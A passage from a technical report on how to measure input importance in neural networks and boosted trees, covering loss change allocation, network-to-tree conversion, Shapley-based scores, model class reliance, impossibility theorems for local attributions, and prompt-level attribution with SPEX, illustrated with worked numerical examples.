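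Each term is one weight's share of the step, and adding a weight's shares over all steps gives its share of the whole training run. As the steps get smaller, the sum becomes an integral along the weights' path. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the shares of all the weights then add up exactly to the final loss minus the initial loss. Like gain, the shares are complete and in units of loss. A negative share means the weight helped to lower the loss.

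Training steps are large enough that the slopes change along the way. In the experiments, using only the slopes at the start of each step overstated the total fall in loss by between 75% and 4,250%. Lan and colleagues therefore average the slopes at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle four times, and split the step into smaller ones if the error is still too large.

In the two-unit network from an earlier section, one gradient step lowered the squared error from 134 to 72. The simple formula predicts a fall of 66.6, while the averaged slopes give the true fall of 61.9. About 10 of that fall comes from the weights on a, 5 from the weights on b, and 47 from the two weights that lead out of the hidden units.

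Lan and colleagues applied the method to small networks that classify images. In an average step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss lowered it, and individual weights kept switching between lowering and raising it. In ResNet-20, a network with 20 layers, a weight reversed direction about once every seven steps, often because it was swinging back and forth across a minimum.

Whole layers could also raise the loss on balance, as the first and last layers did over ten runs of ResNet-20 with a standard optimizer. All the other layers lowered it. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved the final training loss. Lan and colleagues suspected that this layer's updates came too late, because the optimizer's momentum based them on gradients that were nine steps old on average. When they reduced this delay for the last layer, it began to lower the loss, but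 its neighbors lowered the loss less and eventually raised it. A layer's share of the loss change therefore depends on how the other layers move as well as on what the layer contributes to the finished network.

The method needs slopes for the entire training set at every step, whereas ordinary training uses a small batch. For ResNet-20 this took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, so 5,000 steps would take more than a day. The calculation is usually easier for tables. For the heart-disease network, with 270 patients and batches of 32, one full calculation takes about as much computation as eight batches.

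### From weights to inputs

Each first-layer weight belongs to one input, so summing the shares of an input's first-layer weights would give a score resembling gain. No published study seems to have proposed this score, so the following is a derivation. Lan and colleagues come close when they draw one unit's 784 incoming weights as an image, colored by their shares.

The idea works perfectly for a model that is a single weighted sum, provided the inputs are centered and uncorrelated. For the four-point table with y = 10a + 4b, such a model is

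prediction = u × (a − ½) + v × (b − ½) + k

and its average squared error is

¼ × (10 − u)² + ¼ × (4 − v)² + (7 − k)²

Each weight has its own term, so its share depends only on where it starts and ends. If u and v start at 0 and k at 7, training lowers the loss from 29 to 0, and a gets 25 and b gets 4. These equal the tree's gains per row. The learning rate inflates recorded gains but doesn't inflate these shares.

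Centering matters because if the model uses a and b without it, the best value of the constant k is 0 instead of 7, so k has to change during training and receives some of the credit. With very small gradient steps from the same starting values, a gets 19.75, b gets 2.25 and k gets 7.

A column's credit also depends on its units. Suppose the table has an extra column containing the values of a doubled. Its weight has twice the slope of a's weight and moves twice as far, so it gets four times the credit. Of the 25, a would get 5 and the doubled copy 20, although they carry the same information. Scaling all columns to the same variance would give each of the two 12.5.

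Interactions leave some credit without an owner. With centered inputs, Model B from the fever and cough example is

score = 25 + 40 × (f − ½) + 50 × (c − ½) + 80 × (f − ½) × (c − ½)

In a model with one weight for each of these terms, loss change allocation would assign 400 to the weight for fever, 625 to the weight for cough and 400 to the weight for their product. Gain credited the product's 400 to fever and SAGE split it equally between the two symptoms, whereas loss change allocation leaves it with a weight that belongs to both.

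In a deep network, most of the credit can end up in this position. Consider a chain with one input and L weights:

prediction = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L × x

If all L weights start equal, they stay equal, and each gets 1/L of the reduction in loss. With five layers, the first-layer weight gets only 20%, even though x is the only input and accounts for the whole reduction. With several inputs, the other 80% would go to weights in later layers, where the inputs are already mixed, so dividing it among the inputs would require another rule, such as Shapley values.

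The first layer's share also depends on the network's initial weights. In the two-unit network, the first-layer weights get 23% of the loss reduction from a very small first step. Doubling those weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts their share to less than 2%. In ResNet-20, the first layer raised the loss on balance, so the pixels' total importance would be negative, even though the network can't classify an image without them.

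### Later work on training histories

*Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) reduced the computation the method needs and came closest to scoring inputs. It estimates the slopes from sampled batches instead of the whole training set, which only doubled the training time. In a test on 10,000 sentences, the estimate ranked the parts of the network in nearly the same order as the exact calculation, with a rank correlation of 0.905.

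A translation network stores a separate row of weights, called an embedding, for every word. Zhu and colleagues grouped the words and added up their embeddings' contributions to the fall in loss. Frequent words accounted for most of the embeddings' contribution, but the embeddings as a whole contributed very little. They are the only weights that belong to particular words, so a score for words would leave out nearly all of the fall in loss.

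More recent work divides the loss by direction rather than by weight. A direction is a fixed combination of movements in many weights. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) choose directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature and calculate how much movement along each one changes the loss on each training example. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered digit positions, while grouping them by their loss along single directions also recovered the skill of carrying. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) similarly adds up the largest changes over layers and training steps. These methods can show when a network learned something, but they credit skills or directions instead of named inputs.

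*ExPLAIND* (2025) divides a model's predictions among its components, training examples and training steps. Leaving out steps to save time made its reconstruction of the predictions less accurate.

### Turning a network into a tree

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum forward, or off, giving zero. Once it is clear which units are on, the network is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The network from earlier that fits the four-point table is an example:

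prediction = 4 × ReLU(3a + 2b) − 2 × ReLU(a + 2b)

A tree can split first on whether 3a + 2b is above zero, then on whether a + 2b is. It predicts 10a + 4b if both are, 12a + 8b if only the first is, −2a − 4b if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. Its predictions match the network's for every a and b.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that converts larger networks into decision trees. The tree has one level per unit, and every node tests a weighted sum of all the inputs. Each leaf holds a formula instead of a single value. In the paper's experiments, the trees had the same accuracy as the original networks.

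The main difficulty is the size of the tree. A network with 96 hidden units, like the one for the heart data, can produce a tree with up to 2⁹⁶ leaves, or about 8 × 10²⁸. RENTT builds only the paths that rows in the data actually take. That still left 7.6 million nodes for a network with 96 hidden units and 581,012 forest cover records. Monke and colleagues estimate that 10,000 hidden units would require between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. A new patient may follow a path that RENTT didn't build, so the analyst has to keep the original network. The conversion is exact only for activation functions made of straight pieces. Smooth functions such as tanh need an approximation that makes the tree much larger.

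Gain doesn't carry over to this tree, because each split tests a combination of inputs and the gain belongs to the combination. In the example, the first split tests whether 3a + 2b is above zero. It separates the row with target 0 from the other three, for a gain of 65.3 out of 116. The second split separates no more rows, and the formula in the leaf explains the remaining 50.7. The splits also follow the order of the units, which can be rearranged without changing the predictions.

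Monke and colleagues therefore define importance from the formulas in the leaves. An input's effect is its coefficient, and its contribution to one prediction is

contribution of x = coefficient of x in the leaf × value of x

The global score averages the absolute contributions within each leaf and then averages over the leaves. A leaf with one patient counts as much as one with two hundred, so unusual patients can strongly influence the ranking.

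### Are these scores the ground truth?

Monke and colleagues call their scores "ground truth" and judge other methods by how closely they match. They first tested two functions with known answers. For the absolute value of x, the leaf coefficients were correctly −1 and 1. SHAP gave the same pattern shifted down by 0.5, because it measures each prediction from the average prediction instead of from zero. At x = 0.8, the RENTT contribution is 0.8 and the SHAP value is 0.3.

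The second function was 4x₁ + x₂ plus a tiny effect of x₃. RENTT recovered the coefficient of 4, and its global contributions for x₁ and x₂ were 0.39 and 0.10. SAGE gave 0.053 and 0.0029. Monke and colleagues conclude that SAGE underestimates all the inputs and gives x₁ too large a share. But SAGE measures explained variance, which grows with the square of the coefficient, so x₁ should score about 16 times as high as x₂ if both have the same spread. The reported ratio is about 18, so SAGE's answer is correct for the quantity it measures.

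On real data, agreement in ranking varied widely. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between SAGE and RENTT, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no systematic agreement.

| Dataset | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|
| Diabetes, diagnosis | 0.96 |
| Diabetes, progression | 0.86 |
| Iris flowers | 0.83 |
| Wine | 0.77 |
| California house prices | 0.11 |
| Car evaluation | 0.01 |
| Forest cover | −0.44 |

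On the house price data, SAGE ranked median income first by a wide margin, while RENTT ranked latitude above income. For single predictions, RENTT's scores differed by more than 150% from those of SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction. This was true of every real dataset except forest cover, where memory limits ruled out SHAP and LIME.

Monke and colleagues also ran SHAP and LIME on both the network and its equivalent tree. Both methods use only a model's outputs, so their scores for the two should agree apart from sampling error. On several classification datasets, the scores differed by more than 200%. The percentages may be inflated because most of the scores were close to zero, but they are still a reason for caution about the methods' default settings. RENTT's scores have no sampling error, and SHAP took at least 1,800 times as long to compute.

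The tree's exactness proves that the coefficients are right, but not that multiplying them by the input's value is the right way to measure importance. Suppose the table codes b as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The same predictions then require 10a + 4b − 4. The average contribution of a is still 5, but that of b rises from 2 to 6, so b ranks first. Monke and colleagues scale every input to run from 0 to 1, which avoids this case but makes each input's smallest value in the table its reference. A patient's age would then be measured from the age of the youngest patient.

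Leaf coefficients can also miss an input that matters, because they are zero wherever the prediction is flat, as in the blood marker example. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) reports that such flat regions are widespread in networks for images, chemistry and language.

A leaf coefficient is the gradient with respect to the input at that row, so an analyst can get the same local scores without building a tree. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls this calculation Gradient×Input, with zero as the reference. The tree also shows which patients share the same formula, but it does not define importance in a new way. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison may favor the meaning its users prefer. A disagreement with RENTT is therefore evidence of an error only when the other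 method is meant to measure the same quantity.

### Scores from the weights

Older methods compute importance directly from a trained network's weights. Garson's score, in one common form, divides the size of each unit's outgoing weight among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their incoming weights. Olden's score multiplies each incoming weight by the outgoing one, keeping the signs, and adds the products for each input. For the network that fits the four-point table, Olden's score for a is 3 × 4 + 1 × (−2) = 10, and for b it is 2 × 4 + 2 × (−2) = 4.

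| Score | a | b | Share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared first-layer weights | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Garson | 3.07 | 2.93 | 51% |
| Olden | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| RENTT contribution, averaged over rows | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Garson's score ignores signs, so it does not reflect that the second unit partly cancels the first. Olden's score recovers the true coefficients here because both units are on whenever a or b is 1. It fails for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value of x. The weight products are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the only input gets a score of zero.

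*Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks* (2020) extends Olden's idea to deep networks by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products. RENTT's leaf coefficients are the same sums for a ReLU network, taken over only the paths whose units are all active for a given row.

Another method scores an input by how much its first-layer weights vary during training. It uses the training history but not the loss. Lan and colleagues' results suggest a problem, since a weight that swings back and forth across a minimum varies a lot but contributes little to reducing the loss.

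Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, write that many weight-based methods were developed for very shallow networks and work poorly in deeper ones. Their method, SurvNet, scores an input by how strongly the loss responds to its outgoing weights. It adds artificial irrelevant inputs, removes the lowest-scoring inputs and retrains, and uses the surviving artificial inputs to estimate how many of the remaining real ones are false discoveries. In a simulation with 784 independent inputs, of which 64 mattered, it kept about 62 of the relevant inputs and 7 irrelevant ones.

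A harder simulation shows how these scores depend on the network's accuracy. The 64 relevant inputs differed between the two classes only in their spread. The first network did little better than guessing, with an error of 49.4%, and its scores were so poor that Song and Li's method discarded 41 of the relevant inputs. The remaining 23 were still enough to lower the error to 0.5%.

### Networks built to show their inputs

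Some networks make the role of each input visible by design. Neural additive models give each input its own small network and add up the outputs. An analyst can draw each small network as a curve, as with boosted trees that have one split each. Like those trees, neural additive models can't represent interactions. This limitation matters only if the inputs interact. For Model B, the best additive model explains 1,025 of the total variance of 1,425 and misses the 400 that comes from the interaction between inputs.

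Other designs restrict the first layer. LassoNet penalizes the use of inputs and drops them during training, while stochastic gates learn whether to let each input through. Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* that the gates often came close to zero without reaching it, so every input still affected the output.

Their own method trains a network with few connections from the start and replaces weak connections as the network learns. It sums the absolute input gradients over all training epochs, and they found that including this history led to a better choice of inputs than using the final network alone. Selecting inputs by gradient also worked better than selecting them by the size of the first-layer weights on 12 of 18 datasets.

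Atashgahi and colleagues compared methods by keeping the top 100 inputs and training a separate classifier on them. LassoNet was best on ten datasets and their method on seven, but their method used about 88% less computation on average. On handwritten digits, their method reached 96% accuracy against LassoNet's 87%, but on a lymphoma dataset with only 96 samples it reached 66% against 90%. These results measure how useful the selected inputs were to another model, not how much accuracy the restricted networks themselves lose.

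Attention layers learn a weight for each input, which can be used as the input's importance. *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues, 2024) presents sTabNet, which combines an attention layer with a sparse layer that connects related inputs, such as genes in the same biological pathway, to the same unit. On simulated data, sTabNet's attention weights separated relevant inputs from noise better than XGBoost's importance or SHAP values did, and adding more noise inputs didn't weaken them. Removing the inputs with the highest attention also made accuracy drop sharply. On a breast cancer dataset, sTabNet performed about as well as XGBoost, and the attention layer slightly improved its results.

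Attention weights can still have the same rescaling problem as first-layer weights if the layer multiplies each input by its attention weight. Tests by Raieli and colleagues suggest that training usually finds a sensible scale, but the design doesn't guarantee it. The weights are also not in units of loss, so an attention weight of 0.3 doesn't mean that the input accounts for 30% of the model's accuracy.

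## What an importance score can and cannot tell its user

Much of the disagreement about importance scores comes from people asking different questions. Tax auditors want to understand their own model, while researchers who rank blood proteins want to understand heart failure, so a score that suits the auditors can mislead the researchers.

### Equally good models that rely on different inputs

The two questions can have different answers when several models predict equally well. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost and a neural network on the same data and scored both the same way. Their method splits a model's predictions into a constant, one curve per input, one surface per pair of inputs, and so on. Each part contains only what the parts with fewer inputs cannot explain. An input's score is the average absolute height of its curve,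 as a share of the total. Like average SHAP values and unlike gain, this score measures how much an input changes the predictions.

On the Pima diabetes data, with 768 patients and eight inputs, XGBoost had an accuracy of 74% and the network 73%.

| Input | XGBoost | Network | XGBoost, by SHAP | Network, by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | 35.3% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 36.2% |
| X6 | 19.3% | 20.5% | 18.8% | 20.8% |
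| X8 | 17.5% | 9.7% | 17.7% | 9.3% |
| X7 | 12.7% | 9.7% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| X1 | 5.5% | 12.3% | 4.9% | 13.0% |
| Other three together | 9.6% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 11.6% |

The same two inputs rank highest in both models, but X1's importance is more than twice as high in the network as in XGBoost. SHAP values show the same difference, so it comes from the models, not the measure. X1 and X8 together account for 23% of total importance in XGBoost and 22% in the network. The study labels the inputs only by number, but in the dataset's usual column order X1 is the number of pregnancies and X8 is age. Older women have had more pregnancies on average, so the two models may be getting much the same information from different columns.

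On California house prices, the two models have different top inputs. X1 has 33% of the importance in XGBoost but only 22% in the network, where X7 ranks first with 31%. In scikit-learn's version of the data, X1 is median income and X7 is latitude. The network explained slightly less of the variance, 81% against 84%. The tables cover only one model of each kind, so some of the difference in importance may be due to chance in training.

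Retraining a single kind of model can also change the ranking. Caraker and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also estimate how many retrained models an analyst should average over to separate two inputs. If the average gap between two inputs is Δ and the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of σ, the number of models needed is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

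When σ is three times Δ, this comes to 25 models. Their theory also predicts that the problem depends on the kind of model. In the theory's simplest version, boosting gives the first input it uses from a correlated pair 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, or about five times as much at a correlation of 0.9. They had to add a correction factor to match their experiments. In a random forest the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows, and in a neural network it depends on the starting weights.

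### The range over all good models

Retraining only samples the models that one training procedure tends to find. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici ask how much any good model could rely on an input. They measure reliance as a ratio:

reliance on x = loss with x shuffled / loss with the original data

A reliance ratio of 1 means that shuffling x leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling x doubles it. The analyst chooses a class of models and a reference model, then keeps every model in the class whose loss is at most a set amount above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among those models.

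The four-point table with the extra column c, an exact copy of a, shows how wide this range can be. Suppose the target also contains noise with a variance of 1. The formulas 10a + 4b and 10c + 4b then both have a loss of 1. Shuffling a raises the first formula's loss to 51 and leaves the second's unchanged, so reliance on a runs from 1 to at least 51. The formula 30a − 20c + 4b predicts equally well, and its reliance on a is 451. The range has no upper limit unless the class restricts the size of the weights.

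Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They could not inspect the program, so they trained flexible models to predict its violent-crime score for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They then kept every model whose error was within about 10% of the reference model's.

| Shuffled inputs | Reference model | Range over good models |
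|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offenses and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

The ranges do not overlap, so race and sex probably play at most a modest role in the score. This conclusion holds only if at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, directly or through related information. The score could still be unfair, since unequal arrest rates can affect the number of prior offenses.

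In simulations, confidence intervals built from these ranges were two to four times as wide as ordinary ones, but they still contained the true reliance when the model class was moderately wrong and ordinary intervals had begun to fail. Fisher and colleagues computed the range for linear and kernel models and left neural networks as an open problem. An analyst can estimate the range for a network by retraining it many times, but this may miss the extremes.

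### Importance without a particular model

A scientist can also define importance without reference to any trained model. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define it for a whole population:

importance of x = performance of the best possible model − performance of the best possible model without x

Performance can be the share of variance explained, the accuracy or another measure. The definition amounts to removing features and retraining, applied to an ideal model. In the four-point table, the importance of a is 86% of the variance and that of b is 14%, the same as their shares of gain. When c is added as a copy of a, a and c each have an importance of zero, while the pair has 86%.

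The analyst estimates the two ideal models with whichever method predicts best, which may be boosted trees, a network or a weighted combination. Because performance is highest at the ideal model, a small error in the estimated model lowers performance only by about the square of that error. With enough rows, most of the uncertainty comes from the limited sample, and the analyst can calculate a confidence interval for the importance.

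A reliable confidence interval for an importance score requires training on some rows and measuring performance on others. In simulations with up to 4,000 rows, intervals based on random forests reached the intended 95% coverage only with this separation. Testing whether an input has zero importance requires a further separation. If the input is useless, models with and without it perform almost identically on the same rows, and the usual formula for uncertainty is invalid. Williamson and colleagues therefore measure the two models on different rows, which makes the estimate less precise.

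Later work extends the definition. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) defines the payoff of each subset of inputs as the best performance possible with that subset, so column a and its copy would each get half of the 86% instead of zero. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) concentrates on removal but also defines a version that shuffles an input in the best possible model. In the copied-column table, several formulas are equally good and shuffling scores them differently, so only removal gives a definite answer. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) applies the same framework to yes-or-no targets and uses lazy training to avoid fully retraining a network.

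A neural network's lack of gain importance matters little for questions about the world, because the scientist uses the model only as an instrument and can estimate the same quantity with a network or with boosted trees.

### What a local score can hide about its own model

A score can also leave a question about the model it describes unanswered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions about a single row, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk of default, or whether the prediction changes at all when one input varies slightly.

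They treat each question as a hypothesis test in which the user sees only the input's score. One hypothesis might be that the prediction rises with income near this applicant, and the other that it falls. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the score and flips a coin achieves a specificity of exactly 1 − sensitivity. The main theorem says that no test based on the score can do better:

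specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem has three conditions. First, the scores must be complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP scores are both complete and linear, as are those from integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a line from a baseline. Second, the class of models must include ones that combine any behavior near the row with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Third, some baseline rows must lie outside the neighborhood the question is about.

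A model with one input is enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose a blood marker x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the patient has x = 0. Completeness fixes the score as the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. Let

r = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(−x − ½)

which is zero for every x within half a unit of the patient and averages ⅛ overall.

| Prediction near the patient | Formula with a score of 0 | Formula with a score of 5 |
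|---|---|---|
| Rises with x | 10x | 10x − 40r |
| Flat | 0 | −40r |
| Falls with x | −10x | −10x − 40r |

Subtracting 40r lowers the average prediction by 5 without changing anything near the patient. Either score can therefore occur with any of the three behaviors. The general proof extends this to any score and any local behavior. The plain gradient at x = 0 is 10, 0 or −10 in both columns, so it distinguishes the three behaviors directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, although it can fail for larger ones.

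The theorem limits what users can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. For example, a Shapley value close to zero does not in general imply that a feature has no effect, although a clinical-trial study interpreted such values as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival results. Completeness and linearity are compatible, contrary to Caraker and colleagues' summary of the theorem, since SHAP has both properties.

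To see whether trained models behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. On 20 test rows per dataset, they checked whether the scores could be used to tell the direction of an input's effect and whether the prediction was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images.

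Querying the model directly does work. The user changes the input slightly, runs the model again and compares the outputs. If the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, the paper's formula gives the number of random trials needed. Five trials detect a change of 0.01 in the output within 0.05 of the original input 92% of the time, and they never give a false alarm. Searching ten inputs at once for the same kind of change takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. That is feasible for a small model of tabular data but can take a lot of computation for a large network.

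### Global rankings and boosted trees

These theorems concern single rows, and Bilodeau and colleagues distinguish their setting from global importance. If a patient's own score doesn't settle a question about that patient, a global score cannot settle it either. But averaging over rows can show something simpler, whether the model uses an input at all.

Ferrere and colleagues describe a known link between functional ANOVA and SHAP that explains why. For independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is the height of its curve plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. These parts are uncorrelated, so they cannot cancel each other for every row. If an input's average absolute SHAP value over the population is zero, the model's output does not depend on it. In the example above, the formula 10x gives x a SHAP value of 0 for the patient at x = 0 but an average absolute value of 5.

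A gain of zero is equally clear, unlike a zero from removal with retraining. None of these scores is enough to decide a close ranking. The result by Caraker and colleagues about correlated inputs applies directly to global rankings, including those based on gain.

Boosted trees do not meet the formal condition about straight-line pieces, because trees produce steps. The argument still works for them. Suppose a marker has four equally common ranges, and two boosted models make these predictions:

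| | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model 2 | −10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Each model needs at most three single-split trees. Both predict 10 for a patient in the high range and 5 on average, so the marker's SHAP value is 5 in both. Moving the patient to the low range would lower the first model's prediction to 0 and raise the second's to 20.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for trees in general. They start with all the models in a class that make the same prediction for a patient and keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other rows than the full set could. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth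 but informative for shallow trees.

Boosting software usually limits each tree to a few levels, but a single tree that reproduced the sum of 120 four-level trees could need up to 480 levels. A large boosted ensemble therefore probably counts as a deep tree, so the limits on local scores give no reason to prefer boosted trees to networks.

### Replies to the impossibility results

One defense of SHAP is that real models are much simpler than the worst case. Ferrere and colleagues' results partly support this. Curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the predictions of every XGBoost model and neural network on six datasets. On census data, the curves alone reproduced 91% for XGBoost and 94% for the neural network.

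But a model can be a pure sum of curves and still give the same score to a rising and a falling prediction, as the marker tables show. The shape of the curves also matters. If the curve is a straight line, a positive SHAP value for an input above its average does mean that the prediction rises with that input. Günther and colleagues find that gradients also become informative when a model's slopes and curvature are small, though they count an explanation as informative even if it rules out only a few possibilities. They conclude that an explanation can be more useful if it comes with information about how stable or smooth the model is.

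SHAP can be soundly defended here too, because it explains a prediction's distance from the average and not the effect of a change. But accepting that defense means giving up many of the uses that make local scores attractive. Bilodeau and colleagues offer compatible practical advice, which is to state the question precisely and then choose a method that answers it.

### Choosing variables

Someone who wants to use fewer inputs needs to know how well a new model would predict without the ones they drop. Removing inputs and retraining measures this directly, and confidence intervals for population importance show whether a small loss could be due to chance. The analyst should remove correlated inputs as a group, or one at a time with a fresh calculation after each removal. Otherwise a and its copy both look useless, and dropping both loses 86% of the variance.

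With thousands of inputs, retraining for each one may take too long, so an analyst can first use gain to narrow the list, as in the protein studies. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the analyst can also drop an input if even the highest reliance in their range is small, because no good model in the class then depends on it much.

*Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms* (2023) uses population importance to judge selection methods, so the comparison does not depend on the model that any one method uses.

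### Finding leaked information

Sometimes a column contains information that will not be available when the model makes real predictions. A table for predicting heart disease might include a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. A model trained on this table looks very accurate in testing but fails in the clinic.

Gain works well for finding data leaks because a strong leak usually dominates the ranking, which an analyst can check after every training run without extra computation. Gain's bias toward inputs with many categories may cause false alarms, but these are quick to rule out. Shuffling serves the same purpose for a network. Removal is a poor choice because a leak that appears in two columns can score zero in both.

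Gain can miss a code that reveals the diagnosis of one patient in a hundred, because splits that isolate a few rows gain little. No score can distinguish a leak from a legitimate strong predictor, because both predict the target in the table. To tell them apart, the analyst has to find out when and how the value was recorded.

### Reporting what drives a model

A report on a particular model should use scores computed from that model. Shuffling on new rows or SAGE with marginal sampling shows how much the model's accuracy depends on each input. Correlated inputs should appear as a group. Gain can summarize how a boosted model was built, provided it is labeled as such. Population importance is the wrong measure here because it can give a high score to an input the model never uses.

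Instability between training runs matters less when a score is used only to describe one trained model. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the reasons, but the main reason according to SHAP may switch from one feature to the other when the model is retrained, which they compare to a coin flip. The notice concerns the model that made the decision, however, so it can be correct even if a retrained model would have different reasons. The instability becomes a serious problem if the lender presents the reason as a fact about the applicant's ability to repay.

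If the applicant wants to know what would change the decision, the lender should run the model again with a higher income or a lower debt. If an outside auditor cannot run the model, model class reliance may still bound how much the model relies on a variable, as in the COMPAS study.

### Claiming causes

None of the measures in this report shows by itself that an input causes the target. NT-proBNP ranked near the top of the proteins that predict heart failure, but the heart releases it under strain, so it is mainly a sign of that strain. Any good measure would rank it high, yet removing it from the blood would probably not cure the patient.

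Fisher and colleagues work out what a causal reading would require. The input must be a treatment that some patients receive and others do not. The table must include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. For the best possible model under squared error, reliance is then

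1 + (variance of treatment / unexplained variance) × sum over treated and untreated patients of [(average effect)² + variance of the effect]

Suppose half the patients take a drug that lowers blood pressure by 10, and the other inputs leave an unexplained variance of 100. The reliance on the drug is 1 + (0.25/100) × (100 + 100) = 1.5. A drug that raises blood pressure by 10 also scores 1.5. So does a drug with an average effect of zero, if it would lower blood pressure by 10 in half of the treated and half of the untreated patients and raise it by 10 in the rest.

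Therefore, even when every causal assumption holds, the score does not show whether the drug helps. A randomized trial would show this, as would a method that estimates the effect itself under the same assumptions.

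## Images and language, where inputs are not fixed variables

All the measures so far assume that an input means the same thing in every row. In the heart data, column 5 holds the same measurement for every patient. In a table of film reviews with one word per column, the fifth word is "to" in "Her acting never fails to impress" and "mess" in "The plot is a mess". Shuffling column 5 would still give a score, but the score would average over unrelated words. Adding one word at the start of a review would move every other word to a new column. Photographs have the same problem, since a small movement of the camera puts a different part of the scene at pixel 5.

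Boosted trees trained on raw pixels would not help, because the gain for pixel 5 would be credited to a position in the frame and not to anything in the picture. Handwritten digits are a partial exception, since each image centers the digit and the middle pixels have a fairly stable role. Counting how often each word occurs gives text fixed columns, and trees would then produce a gain ranking of words. But the counts discard word order, so "The sequel elevated the original" and "The original elevated the sequel" would become identical rows.

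A single global ranking of inputs would mean little for any model of text or photographs, so a neural network's lack of gain importance matters very little there. Some researchers instead rank the parts of a single prompt or picture. Others rank the features that a network represents internally, which can keep their meaning from one prompt to the next.

### Ranking the parts of one prompt

A single prompt can be turned into a table with fixed columns. Each row is a copy of the prompt with some words replaced by a placeholder, and each column records whether the copy keeps the word at that position. The target is a number computed from the language model's output for that copy. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's score for "positive" when the task is to classify a review. When the model writes an answer, *SPEX* uses the probability that the model, given the masked copy,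 assigns to its original answer.

They illustrate the method with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the model gives these scores, with all the other words kept:

| never | fails | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| masked | masked | 2 |
| kept | masked | −2 |
| masked | kept | −2 |
| kept | kept | 6 |

Either "never" or "fails" alone makes the review look negative, but together they make it look very positive. Adding both raises the score by 4 and their roles are identical, so each word has a Shapley value of 2. Kang and colleagues report the same pattern for real scores. Methods that rate words one at a time give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise.

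SPEX instead gives a number, called a Fourier coefficient, to each group of words. Here the constant is 1, "never" and "fails" have −1 each, and the pair has 3. To recover a score, the analyst adds up the coefficients, reversing the sign of any group in which the copy keeps an odd number of words:

both words kept: 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6

only "never" kept: 1 + 1 − 1 − 3 = −2

The pair has the largest coefficient, so the double negative counts as the main reason for the score. Excluding the constant, the squared coefficients are 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 11, the variance of the four scores. The best model without interactions therefore explains only 2/11, or 18%, of the variance.

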